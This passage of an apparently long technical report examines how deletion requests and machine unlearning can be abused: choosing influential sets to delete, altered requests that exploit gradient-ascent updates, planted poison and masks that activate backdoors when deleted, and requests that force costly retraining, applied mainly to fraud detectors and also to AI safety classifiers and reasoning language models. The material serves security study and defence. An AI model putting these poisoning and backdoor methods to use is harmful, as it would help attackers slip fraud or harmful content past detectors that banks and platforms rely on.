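| Test posts whose prediction changed after retraining | 60% | 44% |
| Average size of the sets found | 415 examples | 239 examples |

The averages amount to 4.3% and 2.5% of the training data, so most of these sets would be too large for one person to have deleted. Some predictions changed after far fewer deletions. In a separate set of film reviews, removing one training review that shared a few words with the test review changed the prediction. On an essay-grading task, the method found a set whose removal changed the prediction for only about one essay in ten. The hate speech results combine changes from hateful to not hateful with changes the other way, so they don't show how many hateful posts would get past the detector.

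Cases near a decision boundary, such as a fraudulent payment that scores just above a bank's threshold, are the easiest to change. Rankings are similar, and are especially sensitive when two models have nearly equal scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first.

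Finding the right set is a problem in itself. Checking every group of 10 examples in a dataset of 100 would take about 200 days at a million groups per second, according to Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*. Groups of 11 would take about four and a half years. Ranking examples one by one is quick but can miss the best set, because examples that matter little alone can matter a great deal together. Konrad and Kuschnig show why with $\hat\beta$, the slope of a fitted line. If $\hat\beta_{-S}$ is the slope after removing the set $S$, then

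$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}$$

where $x_i$ is an example's input, measured after adjusting for other variables, and $r_i$ is its distance from the original line. Each removal changes the numerator and also shrinks the denominator, which magnifies the effect of everything already removed. Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast method that gives the exact best set for this kind of slope. It does not extend to neural networks or decision trees, so an attacker on a modern fraud model would still have to rely on approximations.

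### When the examples are rare

A small share of all the data can contain a large share of the examples that matter. For example, a bank might have a million training examples, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent. An attacker might control 2,000 examples (0.2% of the total) and have them all deleted. The table compares an attacker whose examples are typical of the whole dataset with one whose examples are all fraudulent.

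| | Typical mix | All fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud examples deleted | 20 | 2,000 |
| Fraud examples left | 9,980 | 8,000 |
| Share of fraud examples lost | 0.2% | 20% |
| Fraud as a share of the remaining data | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Both attackers send the same number of requests, but the one whose examples are all fraudulent removes a hundred times as much of the fraud data. Fifty people with 40 fraudulent payments each could do this if the bank had no grounds to refuse their requests.

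The loss could be even more concentrated. If the 2,000 examples all come from one scheme, and the bank has only 2,500 examples of that scheme, it loses 80% of them and has 500 left.

Deletions concentrated in one fraud scheme can be harder to correct for than deletions spread evenly across schemes. As a rough example, suppose a score of 50% means that half of the similar cases in the training data were fraudulent, or one fraud for every legitimate payment. Removing a fifth of the frauds evenly across all schemes leaves 0.8 frauds for every legitimate payment and lowers the score to 44%. The bank can correct for this by lowering its threshold from 50% to 44%. If the deletions instead remove 80% of the frauds in one scheme, the score for a case that resembles only that scheme falls to 17%. Lowering the threshold to 17% for every payment would cause many false alarms.

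This example shows how scarce the fraud data becomes, but its scores come from an idealised model, so it does not measure how much more fraud a real detector would miss. A detector trained on 8,000 frauds may perform as well as one trained on 10,000, and 500 examples may be enough for a scheme that is simple or shares warning signs with other frauds. Only tests on security data can show how much worse a bank's detector would become.

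## Requests that contain altered or invented data

Altered or invented data in a deletion request can change the model's weights only if an approximate unlearning method calculates its update from the data submitted with the request. If the operator fully retrains the model on stored records, the requester gains nothing by altering or inventing data.

### One step of gradient ascent

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, adjusts them the opposite way, to raise the loss on the example to be forgotten:

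$$w' = w + \eta \, \nabla_w \ell(w; x, y)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ for the loss on an example with inputs $x$ and label $y$, and $\eta$ for the step size. The gradient, $\nabla_w \ell$, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The formula does not depend on whether the example was ever in the training set. Gradient-based methods dominate unlearning for large language models, according to a survey by Shankar (2026), *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*.

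Take an invented fraud detector with two inputs: how much newer an account is than average, and how much larger the payment is than average. Negative values mean an older account or a smaller payment. The detector gives both inputs a weight of 1, adds them up, and flags any payment with a score above zero. For an example labelled as fraud, under the usual loss for such a model, the gradient-ascent step becomes

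$$w' = w - \eta (1 - p)\, x$$

where $p$ is the probability of fraud that the detector gives the example, calculated from its score $s$ as $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The table uses a step size of 1. Its last two columns show what happens to a new fraud with inputs (2, −0.5), which is a slightly small payment from a very new account.

| Example the controller unlearns | $p$ | New weights | Score of the new fraud | Result |
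|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (1, 1) | 1.5 | Flagged |
| Genuine fraud, (1, 1) | 0.88 | (0.88, 0.88) | 1.3 | Flagged |
| Altered fraud, (2, −2) | 0.50 | (0, 2) | −1 | Missed |

Unlearning the genuine example shrinks both weights slightly. Unlearning the altered example reduces the weight on account age to zero, so a new account no longer counts as suspicious. The altered example does more damage partly because the requester chose larger inputs that push the two weights in opposite directions. The detector's prediction for it is also uncertain, which makes $1-p$ about four times as large as for the genuine example.

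An unlearning method can have this weakness even if it works perfectly on genuine data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, prove this for a simple model whose weights are the sum of $yx$ over all training examples, where $x$ is an example's inputs and $y$ is its label, 1 or −1. To unlearn an example, the controller subtracts its $yx$, which leaves exactly the model that training without it would have produced. But a requester can shift each submitted example slightly so that subtracting it also removes part of the model's weights. After enough subtractions, the weights point the opposite way and the model misclassifies every example in the retain set. For $n$ training examples and a shift of distance $\varepsilon$, the number of altered examples needed grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$, so they make up a smaller share of a larger training set. The proof assumes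 that each example has far more inputs than there are examples, which is rarely true of payment data.

### Over-unlearning

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, introduced over-unlearning as a threat to cloud services. In their scenario, a developer trains a model and hands it to a service that never receives the training data, so anyone who wants their data forgotten has to upload that data. The service takes a gradient step that overwrites the uploaded images with random noise. An attacker can see only the model's probability for each class. Hu and colleagues compare the result of an attack with the result of unlearning the genuine images by the same method, and count any extra loss of accuracy as over-unlearning.

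Their simplest attack mixed photographs of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 with photographs of another class, cats, in equal parts and submitted the mixtures for unlearning. With 400 images, accuracy on cats fell 1.4 points further than it did with genuine images, and with 2,000 it fell 8.1 points further. The attack had no effect on two other image benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Its effect on CIFAR-10 varied by class. With a weaker mixture and 2,000 images, accuracy fell 2.8 points on cats but no more than 0.2 on birds, horses and ships.

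A second attack, called pushing, worked much better. It makes tiny changes to an image's pixels to move it close to the decision boundary, where the model would assign it to a different class. One version stops just before the boundary, and another goes just past it. Hu and colleagues reason that images near the boundary carry more information for the model to lose. A more concrete reason, from the two-input example, is that gradient ascent takes a larger step when the model is unsure.

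The original model recognised 878 test photographs of aeroplanes. The table shows how many of these it still recognised after unlearning. The 400 submitted images made up a tenth of the aeroplane images in the training set, and the 2,000 made up half.

| Images the service unlearned | 400 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine aeroplanes | 817 | 708 |
| Aeroplanes pushed towards a boundary with any class | About 290 | About 20 |
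| Aeroplanes pushed just short of the boundary with cats | 509 | 26 |
| Aeroplanes pushed just past the boundary with cats | 538 | 31 |

Altering images to push them towards a particular class also gave the attacker some control over which wrong answers the model gave. After the model unlearned 2,000 images altered to fall just short of the boundary with cats, it labelled 378 of the 878 aeroplanes as cats, compared with 5 after it unlearned genuine images. A fraudster would want the same kind of error, with fraudulent payments labelled as legitimate.

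An operator who checks only overall accuracy could miss the loss of a whole class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, unlearning pushed images never reduced overall accuracy by more than 0.6 points beyond the effect of unlearning genuine ones. But Hu and colleagues also pushed 200 photographs of apples towards the sweet pepper class, and after unlearning them, the model recognised only 2 of the 71 test apples it had recognised before. After unlearning genuine apple photographs, it still recognised 54.

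The damage also depended on the type of network. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, deleting 400 altered images reduced overall accuracy by nearly 6 points more than deleting genuine ones, but in a ResNet the extra loss was between 1 and 2.5 points.

### Searching for the most damaging request

Pushing relies on a rule of thumb about which images do most harm. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang and colleagues instead searched directly for images that would make the unlearned model as bad as possible. The attacker solves

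$$\max_X \; G(X), \qquad G(X) = L_{\text{retain}}\big(U(\theta, X, y, D_{\text{retain}})\big)$$

where $X$ is the set of images to submit, with labels $y$. The unlearning method $U$ starts from the current model $\theta$ and may also use the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the unlearned model's loss on the retain set, which it should still classify correctly. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The inner one is the unlearning, and the outer one adjusts the images to make its result worse.

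The white-box attack uses a full copy of the model. It starts from genuine training images, simulates the unlearning, and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the final loss. It then changes the pixels to raise that loss and repeats the process, up to several thousand times. The resulting images look almost the same as the originals. For CIFAR-10, 1,000 rounds took little more than a minute on one graphics processor.

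A black-box attacker cannot see the weights and has to estimate the effect of each change. They add a small random pattern $\Delta$ to the images, subtract the same pattern from another copy, and compare the losses that result from unlearning each version:

$$\nabla G(X) \approx \frac{G(X + \Delta) - G(X - \Delta)}{2}\,\Delta$$

This attack requires less knowledge than the white-box attack but a lot of feedback, because the attacker must learn the loss after each of many trial unlearnings. A controller that processes deletion requests once a month would not provide that feedback.

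Huang and colleagues tested three unlearning methods:

- plain gradient ascent on the submitted images;
- gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, to preserve accuracy there;
- gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's answers on the retain set.

In the paper's headline results, the attack reduced test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet in the white-box setting, and to 8.5% and 1.3% in the black-box setting. Both CIFAR-10 figures are below the 10% expected from guessing at random among its ten classes. Unlearning the same number of genuine CIFAR-10 images left test accuracy at 87% to 88%.

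The black-box figure for CIFAR-10 is inconsistent with the paper's detailed results, in which the largest drop in test accuracy is 38 points, which would leave accuracy at roughly 50%. The detailed results also show that the drop depends heavily on the number of images. The next table gives the average drop in accuracy on the retain set, in percentage points, for plain gradient ascent. Each average covers five random starting sets, with the attack settings that worked best.

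| Images submitted | CIFAR-10, white-box | ImageNet, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 79.6 | 27.0 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 15.6 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 11.9 | 26.4 |

Ten images are 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Cianfarani and Cohen's requester did less damage with 36% of the same benchmark, but could use only genuine images, and the model was fully retrained after the request. Here, any request of up to 100 images led to a single update of the weights, much like the step in the two-input example.

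Black-box attacks worked better with fewer images because each extra image adds thousands of pixel values to search. Results varied widely between starting sets, especially on ImageNet. With ten ImageNet images, the white-box attack did worse on average than the black-box attack, even though the white-box attacker had more information.

The two methods with extra protection for the retain set did no better than plain gradient ascent. The largest white-box drops were at least 89 points for both methods on both benchmarks. An attacker also did not need to know which of the three methods the controller used, because CIFAR-10 images designed for one still caused drops of more than 91 points under the others.

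Moving the attack to a different model was harder. Huang and colleagues trained their own network on CIFAR-10, used it to design the images, and submitted them to a model whose training details they didn't know. Ten images reduced accuracy on the retain set by 48 percentage points on average, but 100 images reduced it by less than 4. An attacker with no training images could start the black-box search from random pixels. Ten images made this way reduced accuracy by 67 points, although a person would easily see that they weren't photographs.

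Huang and colleagues were also able to target a single class, greatly reducing accuracy there while keeping the drop in the other classes below 10 points. This suits a fraudster better than a large drop across all classes, which any operator would notice.

All these experiments unlearned only the attacker's images. A large system would receive ordinary people's requests at the same time, and *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* suggests these could either add to the damage or stabilise the model.

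### Attacks on chosen cases

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who asks a data controller to correct their data instead of deleting it, perhaps by complaining that it is noisy. The model then unlearns the difference between the old and new versions. With small, carefully chosen corrections, the attacker can make the updated model assign a specific test image to a wrong class of their choice, such as labelling a bird as a dog.

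Later that year, much the same group extended the idea to full deletion in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues). Their static attack submits all its requests at once. The attacker picks genuine training examples whose removal should make the model assign a chosen test case to a chosen wrong class. To make the search manageable, the attack first allows partial deletion of each example, on a scale from 0 to 1, then rounds each value to full deletion or none.

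Across five unlearning methods, the attack succeeded for 67% to 82% of its targets on CIFAR-10. On Diabetes, a dataset of health survey answers with 21 numerical inputs, it succeeded for 74% to 100%. Random deletions succeeded less than 15% of the time, except with SISA, the sharding method, on Diabetes, where they succeeded 47% of the time and the attack succeeded 74% of the time.

The survey data resembles a bank's data more than photographs do, since each case is a row of numbers. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether requests that had succeeded on one test case changed the model's answers for similar cases. For groups of 50, the success rate was still 100% on Diabetes and 85% on CIFAR-10, under one unlearning method each. One set of deletions might therefore work for a series of similar frauds, although nobody tested this on payments.

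Zhao and colleagues' sequential attack works on a stream of requests to add, delete or modify data. The attacker owns no training data but can tamper with requests as they arrive, for example by turning a deletion into a slight modification. A program trained by trial and error selects which requests to alter and how, and aims to alter few of them to avoid suspicion. Over 300 requests, the attack steadily moved the model's weights closer to those of a faulty model chosen by the attacker, while random changes did not. This result is a distance between weights, so it does not show how many more mistakes the model made. The attacker would also need a security breach to change other people's requests, because a deletion right does not allow that.

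Later work changed the goal of the attack. A 2024 paper, *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, examined whether unlearning makes a model easier to fool with inputs designed to deceive it. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) presented requests that distort a model's confidence without changing its answers. After such an attack, a bank that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers could send them the wrong ones.

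Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, attacked language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They wanted the model to give a wrong answer and support it with convincing reasoning, because a reader would quickly notice reasoning that contradicted the answer. In their main test, two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The attacks targeted 20 reviews that the models had classified correctly. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the answer became wrong and another language model rated the reasoning as consistent with the wrong answer.

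Chen and colleagues chose what to delete by calculating the direction in which the weights would have to move to produce the false reasoning and answer, then looking for training examples whose unlearning would move them the same way. In one version, the attacker could request the deletion of genuine examples only. In another, the attacker added 20 invented tokens, or word fragments, to each example before submitting it.

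Altered examples consistently did more harm than genuine ones, because the attacker could design the tokens instead of using those already in the training set. When the requests covered 5% of the training data, altered examples succeeded about three times as often as examples with random tokens. Deliberately selecting genuine examples also worked better than selecting them at random, so a controller that rejected every altered example would weaken the attack but not stop it.

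The attack also transferred between models and to a similar dataset. Chen and colleagues report transfer scores of 0.85 and 0.94 for two pairs of models, but they scaled these scores against the highest success rate, so they do not show how often the attack worked. The models were small by 2026 standards, and 20 film reviews are a narrow test.

### When the provider uses its own copy

In Hu and colleagues' scenario, the service has to rely on the requester's copy of the data. They defend this by noting that people may not want a cloud service to store their data, and that the service may prefer not to hold it because of data protection law. A controller might also have erased its training data after finishing the model. In either case, the requester may have the only copy.

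For controllers that still have the training data, Huang and colleagues propose finding the closest stored match to each submitted image and unlearning that instead. The attacker's changes then never reach the model. The controller also has to confirm that the match belongs to the requester. Otherwise, someone could submit an imitation of another person's record and have the original unlearned.

Checking requests against a stored copy of the training data stops altered data, but the requester can still choose which genuine examples to submit, and some choices badly damage a model that unlearns by gradient ascent. Huang and colleagues unlearned 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 training images, one set at a time. A typical set left the model with an error rate of 3.8% on the retain set, but the worst set left it with 30.9%. The choice of images mattered much less when they retrained from scratch.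 Addressing this weakness therefore requires retraining or a more stable unlearning method.

Deletion requests that contain altered data are poorly suited to attacking most fraud detectors. A bank calculates a payment's inputs from its own logs. A customer who asks for deletion gives a name or an account number, and the bank finds the matching rows itself. The attack is more plausible where people hold their own copies of what they contributed, such as photographs, messages or prompts.

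The problem is less settled for language models. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods for these models require the requester to supply the text to be forgotten. It proposes that the requester give only a name, and that the provider identify what the model has learned about that name and unlearn it. This would prevent requesters from submitting invented text.

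A request that contains only names can still cause damage. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to make a language model lose knowledge of a target without naming it. A model may store knowledge about unrelated things in overlapping patterns of activity, so unlearning one can damage another. The attacker therefore requests the removal of other entities whose patterns overlap with the target's.

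Li and colleagues tested this attack on two language models, using gradient ascent and one other approximate method. They scored the models' answers about each entity from 0 to 1. The attack lowered scores for the targets by 0.331 on average, compared with 0.052 when the attacker named the same number of entities at random. It lowered scores for unrelated entities by only 0.082. An attacker without access to the model's internals could choose the names using a related model, but this usually did less damage.

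In these experiments the provider built the forget set itself, so there was no altered data to reject. The damage came from the approximate update, which changed more than the requested knowledge. But the attacker needed many names to choose from. Li and colleagues let the attacker pick from up to 100,000 entities in a public knowledge base, whereas a deletion right covers only data about the person who makes the request. The experiments measured factual knowledge and did not test whether a safety classifier would start to miss harmful prompts.

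## Data planted in order to be deleted later

Checking each deletion request against the stored training data blocks requests that contain altered examples, but it doesn't help if an attacker planted the stored data. In a masked attack, the attacker contributes poison and a mask, which is data that cancels the poison's effect, and later has only the mask deleted.

### Why exact retraining activates the poison

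A hypothetical detector scores a payment by the share of similar past payments that were fraudulent, and flags scores of 50% or more. The bank has ten correctly labelled records of one unusual kind of payment, eight of them fraudulent. The attacker adds 30 more payments of this kind labelled legitimate as poison, and 40 labelled fraudulent as a mask.

| Training data for this kind of payment | Labelled fraudulent | Total | Score | Result |
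|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest records | 8 | 10 | 80% | Flagged |
| Honest records, poison and mask | 48 | 80 | 60% | Flagged |
| Honest records and poison, after the mask is gone | 8 | 40 | 20% | Missed |

Exactly unlearning the masking data must leave a detector that misses the fraud, because a detector trained without that data misses it. A more faithful unlearning method only reproduces this result more closely.

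Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Poison*, showed that a mask can cancel poison perfectly in one simple case. Suppose that labels $y$ are 1 or −1, and that the loss on an example $x$ is $-y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's score. For each poisoned example, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label. The losses on the two examples then sum to zero:

$$-y f(x) - (-y) f(x) = 0$$

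An attacker can mask a poisoned example with an identical copy that has the opposite label. Training then proceeds as if neither example were there, whatever the model's weights are. Deleting the copy gives the poisoned example its full effect. But an operator could easily find such a mask by searching for identical examples with opposite labels.

Di and colleagues' main method avoids this by giving every image its correct label and changing the pixels only slightly. The attacker picks one target image, designs poison that makes the model misclassify it, and then designs a mask that pulls the model back towards the right answer. To do this, the attacker adjusts the mask images to minimise

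$$\psi = 1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta \ell(x^*, y^*),\; \sum_i \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i)\Big)$$

where $x^*$ is the target image, $y^*$ is its correct label, and $\Delta_i$ is the change to mask image $x_i$. When $\psi$ is near zero, training on the mask moves the weights in the same direction as training on the correctly labelled target would. The calculation requires a similar trained model, which an attacker could build if they had the training data.

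On CIFAR-10, the poison and the mask each amounted to 0.6% of the clean data. In trials where the poison worked, the mask hid it at least 70% of the time on four types of network and about 30% of the time on two others. Overall accuracy barely changed. On two sets of larger photographs, the planted images made up about 13% of the training set, and the poison worked in only 25% to 50% of trials. Each setting had at most ten trials, so these rates are rough.

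An attacker can improve their chances by testing sets of planted data on their own model and submitting only one that worked. Di and colleagues calculate that ten attempts raise a 20% chance of success to about 90%, though this assumes that results on the attacker's model predict results on the real one.

### Backdoors that a deletion activates

A backdoor makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph. It would be more useful to a fraudster than a single misclassified case, because the same trigger works repeatedly. Researchers measure a backdoor by its success rate, the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer.

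*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) describes the simplest masked backdoor, which requires no access to the model or to anyone else's data. The poison images contain the trigger and have the wrong label, while the mask images contain the trigger and a little random noise, and have the correct label. With five mask images for every poison image, the backdoor's average success rate on CIFAR-10 across four kinds of trigger was 18%, compared with 99% without a mask. It returned to 99% after exact unlearning of the mask images. Results were similar on three other image benchmarks, including one of traffic signs. Three standard detection tools also stopped detecting the backdoor when there were enough mask images.

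Varying the amount of noise over a wide range made little difference, which suggests that the correct labels account for most of the masking. The attack requires a lot of data, however. The planted images amounted to between 6% and 60% of the clean data, depending on the trigger. A human reviewer might also notice that the poison is mislabeled.

*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs no mislabelled images. One neural network generates triggers that are hard to see, and another generates the mask, which hides the effect of the poison until it is deleted. The attacker trains both networks using a simulation of the victim's training and unlearning. The attacker then plants poison equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and a mask equal to 3%, and later requests the deletion of 250 of the 1,500 mask images. When gradient ascent was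 used to unlearn those images, the attack's success rate rose from 13% to 88%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93% to 83%, which an operator would probably notice, but deleting the same number of clean images caused a comparable drop.

With SISA, the sharding method, the success rate rose from 9% to 89% and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. This is puzzling because SISA retrains without the deleted images, and five sixths of the mask was still in the training set. In a separate test without shards, a model trained with only 1,000 mask images had a success rate of 22%, so removing 250 of the 1,500 should have had a much smaller effect. The evidence from ReVeil is easier to interpret because the attacker removes the whole mask.

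Deletion can also strengthen a weak backdoor that has no mask. In one attack from *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker hid a trigger in correctly labelled images that made up 1% of the training set. The backdoor was only partly dormant, succeeding 37% of the time before any deletion. The attacker then searched their own data for images whose unlearning would strengthen it. Unlearning those images raised the success rate to 58% when the attacker owned a tenth of the training set, and to 86% when they owned half.

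Another version needs no planted data. The attacker searches for a set of their own genuine images to delete, together with a trigger that will make the model misclassify images after the deletion. The search balances high accuracy on ordinary images, the chosen wrong answer on triggered ones, and few deletions. An attacker whose images made up a tenth of the training set reached a 72% success rate by deleting 2.1% of all images. One whose images made up half reached 92% by deleting 4.1%, but the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 79%. Random deletions with a random trigger succeeded about 2% of the time. These results come from approximate unlearning, so they don't show that the same deletions would create a backdoor under full retraining.

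An ensemble, in which several models vote on the answer, is harder to attack because the attacker has to mislead several of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their planted backdoor on SISA with five shards, and the backdoor still did better than random deletions. But they tripled the share of poisoned data to 3% and assumed that the attacker knew the shard models and which shards held the attacker's own data.

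In federated learning, many parties train one model by sending updates to its weights instead of raw data. Li and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues that adapts the masked backdoor to this setting, again using a legitimate unlearning request to activate it. The planted examples would be harder to inspect here because the coordinator never receives them.

An operator who finds only some of the poisoned examples may not be able to remove a backdoor by retraining the model without them. The new model learns the same trigger from the examples the operator missed. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reports that full retraining undid only 41% of the poison in tests, compared with 94% for an unlearning method designed for this problem.

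### Useful data that does harm when unlearned

Planted data can also help a model during training and harm it only when the controller unlearns the data. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) create such data by dataset condensation, which compresses the information in many images into a few synthetic ones. The attacker contributes these images with correct labels and later asks the controller to unlearn them. If the controller uses an approximate unlearning method, the model also loses much of what it learned from similar ordinary images.

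The attacker submits exactly the data they contributed, so the deletion request passes a hash check, which compares digital fingerprints of the submitted and stored data. Four tools for finding poisoned training data detected none of the condensed images, though they caught 57.5% to 100% of conventional poison.

Ma and colleagues tested three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker might get the whole training set from a dishonest developer, get part of it from other contributors, or have none of it and use a similar public dataset. The table gives the range of test accuracy across four approximate unlearning methods. MNIST-M contains handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, and Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs.

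| Training data the attacker knew | Benchmark | Share deleted | Accuracy after unlearning ordinary images | Accuracy after unlearning planted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 86–90% | 10–70% |
| 2% | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 87–90% | 10–78% |
| None | MNIST-M | 0.33% | 94–99% | 69–83% |
| None | Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 70–74% | 48–69% |

The drops to 10%, no better than guessing, came from amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the weight changes that the controller recorded while training on the deleted data. The other three methods caused much smaller drops. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the attacker knew none of the training data, their drops were 5 to 11 points larger than with ordinary images.

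Full retraining should prevent this harm. Ma and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 model without the planted images, and it reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for a model trained with them. Leaving out the planted images did not reduce accuracy, so the damage came from the unlearning update.

### Making deletion expensive

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked the cost of unlearning instead of the model's accuracy. Their target was a form of certified unlearning, which makes quick approximate updates but guarantees that the result is statistically close to a retrained model. The method works for linear models, which score a case by a weighted sum of its inputs. It adds random noise during training to hide small errors in later updates, and keeps a running upper limit on the total error, $\beta$. Each deletion increases it:

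$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma \, \lVert X \rVert \, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert \, \lVert X \Delta\theta \rVert$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, $X$ contains the inputs of the remaining examples, and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. Once $\beta$ exceeds the amount the noise can hide, the controller must retrain from scratch, which resets $\beta$ to zero but takes about a thousand times as long as a quick update.

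The attacker slightly alters their own examples before training so that deleting those examples will shift the weights as far as possible. Because $\Delta\theta$ appears twice in the formula, doubling the shift quadruples the amount added to $\beta$. The next table shows how many deletion requests the controller could handle before it first had to retrain.

| Dataset | Ordinary data | Planted data |
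|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 72 | 19 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s only | 132 | 8 |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 39 |
| Sensor recordings of human activity | 42 | 9 |

The planted examples always made up less than 1% of the training set and barely changed the model's accuracy, so an accuracy test would not reveal them. Attackers who used similar data instead of the real training set did about equally well. With less noise in training, the first planted deletion could force a retrain. The effect lasted through 500 planted requests for the 3s and 8s, about 8% of which forced a retrain, compared with 0.7% for ordinary data.

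The attack can make deletion slow and computationally demanding, but it doesn't make a detector miss anything. A controller that handles all its requests in one scheduled retraining is unaffected, because planted data can't increase the number of retrainings. Marchant and colleagues found that a certified method can also resist the attack better if training limits the size of the weights more strictly. For the 3s and 8s, this raised the number of planted requests it could handle before retraining from 8 to 512, but reduced accuracy from about 95% to 92%.

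### How the attacks compare

The figures below are for CIFAR-10, except Marchant and colleagues' figures, which are for handwritten 3s and 8s. For attacks with several settings, the table shows one of those discussed above or gives a range.

| Attack | What the attacker plants | Planted share | What the request removes | Measured effect | Does it work under exact retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
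| Di and colleagues | Poison and mask, correctly labelled | 0.6% each | The mask | One chosen image misclassified | Yes |
| Alam and colleagues | Wrongly labelled poison, correctly labelled mask | 6–60% of the clean data | The mask | Backdoor success rises from 18% to 99% | Yes |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | Poison and mask, correctly labelled | 1% and 3% | A sixth of the mask, or 0.5% of the training set | Backdoor success rises from 13% to 88% | Reported for SISA, but puzzling |
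| Liu, Wang and colleagues, with planting | Correctly labelled images with a trigger | 1% | 3.9% of the training set | Backdoor success rises from 37% to 86% | Tested only on SISA, with 3% poison |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, without planting | Nothing | None | 4.1% of the training set | Backdoor success reaches 92% | Not shown |
| Ma and colleagues | Condensed, useful images | 0.2% | All the planted images | Accuracy falls to 10–70% | No |
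| Marchant and colleagues | Slightly altered examples | Under 1% | Planted examples, one at a time | Requests before retraining fall from 132 to 8 | Retraining is the harm |

### Detectors that learn from outsiders

To plant data, an attacker has to get chosen examples into the training set and be able to predict how they will be labeled. None of these experiments used data from payments, user reports or appeals, so the risk to detectors that rely on such data has to be judged from how they collect it.

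Anyone with a bank account can add transactions to a fraud detector's training data. They may also influence the labels, since a bank is likely to treat a disputed payment as fraud and an undisputed one as legitimate. But the bank calculates the detector's inputs itself, so the tiny adjustments used in the image attacks are hard to reproduce. For example, an attacker who wants an account to be three months older has to wait three months.

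User reports give outsiders more direct control, because a person who reports a message as spam also suggests its label. A coordinated group could send many reports. But the reported message usually belongs to someone else, so a platform that deletes the reporter's data may still keep the message and its label. To reliably get the messages deleted later, the attackers would have to control the accounts that posted them.

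Appeals are a poor way to plant thousands of examples. A successful appeal can change a label from fraudulent to legitimate, but if a human reviews each appeal, the attacker must persuade a reviewer every time.

Detectors trained on uploaded images most closely resemble the ones in the experiments. Di and colleagues imagine an attacker who plants masked poison in a social media platform's moderation system, then requests deletion shortly before an election so that the system classes a damaging image of a politician as safe. Alam and colleagues point to facial recognition systems trained on photographs collected from the web, where an attacker could contribute images without access to the model. Both scenarios are hypothetical. Outsiders could not plant data this way in a detector trained only on examples written by the operator's own staff.

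Masked attacks are also harder to carry out against fraud detectors. The mask has to cancel the effect of poison that makes a fraud look legitimate, so it would consist mostly of examples labelled as fraud. The attacker would then have to ask the bank to delete records of apparent fraud, which it has more reason to keep than almost any other customer data.

The mask might also be large enough to notice. If a bank has a million training examples and 10,000 of them are fraudulent, a mask equal to 3% of the training set would add 30,000 apparent frauds, three times as many as the bank already had. A smaller mask might be enough when fraud is rare, but none of these experiments tested this on fraud data.

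The poison might take effect in some detectors without any deletion request. Suppose a bank trains its detector only on the past twelve months of payments. If an attacker plants the mask a month before the poison, the mask will drop out of the training data first. For the next month, any newly trained detector would learn from the poison without the mask. Refusing deletion requests would not prevent this.

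## How exposed working fraud detectors and AI safety classifiers are

Researchers have tested most of these attacks on photographs, but fraud and intrusion detectors mostly score rows of numbers, often with simpler models. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) describes linear models as widely used for detecting fraud, spam and malware. Many network intrusion detectors combine decision trees. *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (Magalhães, Maia and colleagues, 2026) notes that most unlearning research deals with images and deep networks, leaving this kind of data less studied.

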